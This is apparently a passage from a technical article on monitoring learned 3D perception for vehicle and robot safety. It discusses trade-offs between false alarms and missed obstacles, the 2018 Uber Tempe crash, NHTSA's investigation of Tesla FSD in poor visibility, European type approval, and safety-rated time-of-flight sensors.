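An engineer can also inspect the residuals, but they are less informative than those of a classical pipeline. In MASt3R-SLAM without camera calibration, they measure how well one of the network's predictions agrees with another. If the network stretches every corridor by 5%, its predictions agree and the residuals stay small. A robot that returns to its starting point can detect a scale that drifted along the way, because the two ends of the map no longer fit together, but it can't detect a scale that was 5% wrong throughout.

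The correction may also come too late. When a robot closes a loop after five minutes, the optimiser can correct the map, but the robot has already driven through the corridor using the uncorrected distances. The manufacturer still has to justify using the front end's latest estimate for braking.

### What do false alarms cost?

A monitor that stops the car at the slightest doubt would miss very little, but the car would be unusable. With several sensors, the rule for combining their votes determines how misses trade off against false alarms. Suppose each sensor misses one obstacle in 10,000 and wrongly reports an obstacle under one bridge in 1,000, and that the sensors make both kinds of error independently.

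| The car brakes if | Missed obstacles | Needless braking under bridges |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor reports an obstacle | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Either of two sensors does | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 500 |
| Both of two sensors do | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| At least two of three sensors do | 1 in 33 million | About 1 in 330,000 |

Two-out-of-three voting improves both rates compared with a single sensor, while each two-sensor rule improves one rate and worsens the other. In practice, common-cause failures make both rates worse.

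Needless braking can cause a rear-end collision, so Werling and colleagues give it its own safety requirement. The danger depends on how hard the car brakes and what is behind it. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the road-safety agency NHTSA ended the investigation because the demonstrated hazard was low. That decision covered one set of vehicles and doesn't mean that a monitor may trigger needless braking without limit.

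For a robot, false alarms mostly waste time. If a monitor checks the scene ten times a second and raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 checks, the robot stops about every 100 seconds. If each restart takes five seconds, the robot loses almost 5% of its working time, and the operator has a good reason to turn down the monitor's sensitivity.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't approve vehicles, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

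The car had cameras, radar and lidar, and it detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then changed its classification of her several times, between vehicle, bicycle and other object. Each time, it discarded her previous path, so it couldn't predict that she was walking into the car's lane. It also had no provision for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The redundant sensors couldn't make up for these failures because a single program interpreted all their data.

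Uber had also built in a one-second delay to deal with false alarms. When the system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, it suppressed hard braking for that second while it verified the danger, and the car travelled about 19 m. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have served as an independent checker, but Uber disabled it during automated driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with this system active. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

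The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. The investigation therefore assessed the whole system, including the company and the operator, rather than the accuracy of a 3D network.

### Tesla's monitor for poor visibility

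NHTSA is investigating whether the monitor in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone, is defective. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began to abandon radar in mid-2021 and added software that is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

NHTSA identified nine Tesla crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare, fog or airborne dust. In the crashes it reviewed, the software didn't recognise the poor visibility, or it gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla started work on an update in June 2024 and concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also believes that crashes may have been under-reported because of gaps in Tesla's data.

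A warning has to come early enough for the driver to act on it. If a driver needs 2.5 seconds (an illustrative assumption) to notice a warning and press the brake, the car travels 35 m in that time at 50 km/h and needs another 16 m to stop, so the warning must come at least 51 m before the obstacle. In fog with 40 m of visibility, a monitor that triggers only when the obstacle should be visible will always be too late, so it has to react to the fog itself.

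In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which is often the last stage before a recall. The agency's questions to Tesla in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) are close to what an assessor would want to know about any learned monitor. NHTSA asked for:

- the number of correct alarms, false alarms and missed conditions, with the thresholds behind them
- the number of training and test examples that show fog, glare or dust
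- the time from the first sign of poor visibility to its recognition, and from there to the driver's alert
- any loss of detection that resulted from changes meant to reduce false braking

NHTSA also asked why Tesla had changed the alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime, and requested all material on an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla's answers were due in August 2026. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the analysis as under way and put the number of vehicles at 3,203,754. NHTSA suspects a defect in the monitor and its warning but has not established one. It is not judging whether cameras and a network are acceptable in principle.

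Elon Musk has defended the decision to drop radar by saying that vision had become so good that radar made the signal noisier, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Radar can add noise when software blends both sensors into one estimate and gives the worse one too much weight. Musk's argument is weaker against a separate radar channel that can only request braking and never changes the camera's estimate. Such a channel would still cause some false alarms, but radar would have been most useful in the fog and dust that NHTSA describes.

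A supervising driver, like any second channel, can fail in the same conditions as the system, since fog obscures the driver's view as well as the camera's. A driver who catches 99 out of 100 errors makes the combination a hundred times safer than the system alone. If months of smooth driving make her less attentive and she catches only 90, the combination is only ten times safer. An improvement to the network could therefore be partly lost if it makes the driver less attentive.

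Digital Trends reports that a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California in October 2026. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD switched on, but they had not confirmed that the system was active.

### The European approval of Tesla's supervised system

Tesla sought European approval through the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. In November 2025, the company said it would show compliance with UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance and request exemptions for functions the rules didn't yet cover, such as lane changes that the car initiates while the driver's hands are off the wheel. Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation permits such exemptions for new technology, but the manufacturer must provide test results showing that the new function is at least as safe as the rules require.

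An authority can first grant a provisional approval for its own country. Other member states may accept it, but approval for the whole EU requires a vote. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) reports that at least twelve EU countries had allowed the system by December 2026, including Italy since November, and that EU-wide approval still needed a qualified majority. This pattern fits the Article 39 procedure and implies that the RDW had granted a provisional approval.

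An approval on this basis applies to the whole car with a driver who watches the road and remains responsible. It doesn't certify the network's distance estimates for a driverless car, so a manufacturer couldn't cite the approval as evidence that a feed-forward 3D model's error rate is low enough for one.

### Safety-rated 3D sensors for robots

Robot makers can already buy 3D sensors with a safety rating. SICK sells the safeVisionary2, a time-of-flight camera rated at performance level c under ISO 13849. Pilz's older SafetyEYE used several cameras to monitor the space around a machine and reached the stricter level d. Veo Robotics obtained a level d certificate for FreeMove, which used several time-of-flight cameras to monitor the distance between people and a robot arm.

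A time-of-flight camera emits light and measures how long it takes to return. A delay of 20 nanoseconds corresponds to a distance of 3 m. In the safeVisionary2, the rated function compares the measured points with a protective field, a volume the robot maker defines in advance, and triggers a stop if something enters it. The assessment covers this function and its electronics, self-tests and detection capability, but not anything else a robot maker does with the images.

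The same camera also outputs 3D data for navigation. A robot maker could feed that data into a neural network that decides whether an obstacle is a person, but level c wouldn't apply to the network's decision. When an advertisement mentions both AI and a safety rating, the buyer should check the certificate to see whether the rated function includes the network. If it does, the rating would need evidence about the errors the network makes when the hardware is working properly, which the standard's failure-rate calculation doesn't provide.

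If FreeMove's cameras couldn't see into a space, the system also assumed that a person might be there. VGGT does the opposite when it fills in a surface hidden from view. A robot maker could combine the two approaches by using a feed-forward 3D model to plan the arm's movements and a rated sensor that can stop the arm. The model could then misjudge a box without endangering anyone, as long as the sensor detected people reliably and the protective field was large enough.

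Transparent objects are a common cause of failure for time-of-flight cameras and the confidence scores of feed-forward models. The camera's light mostly passes through clear glass, and the confidence scores do not single out transparent objects. A mobile robot approaching a glass door could therefore get no warning from either.
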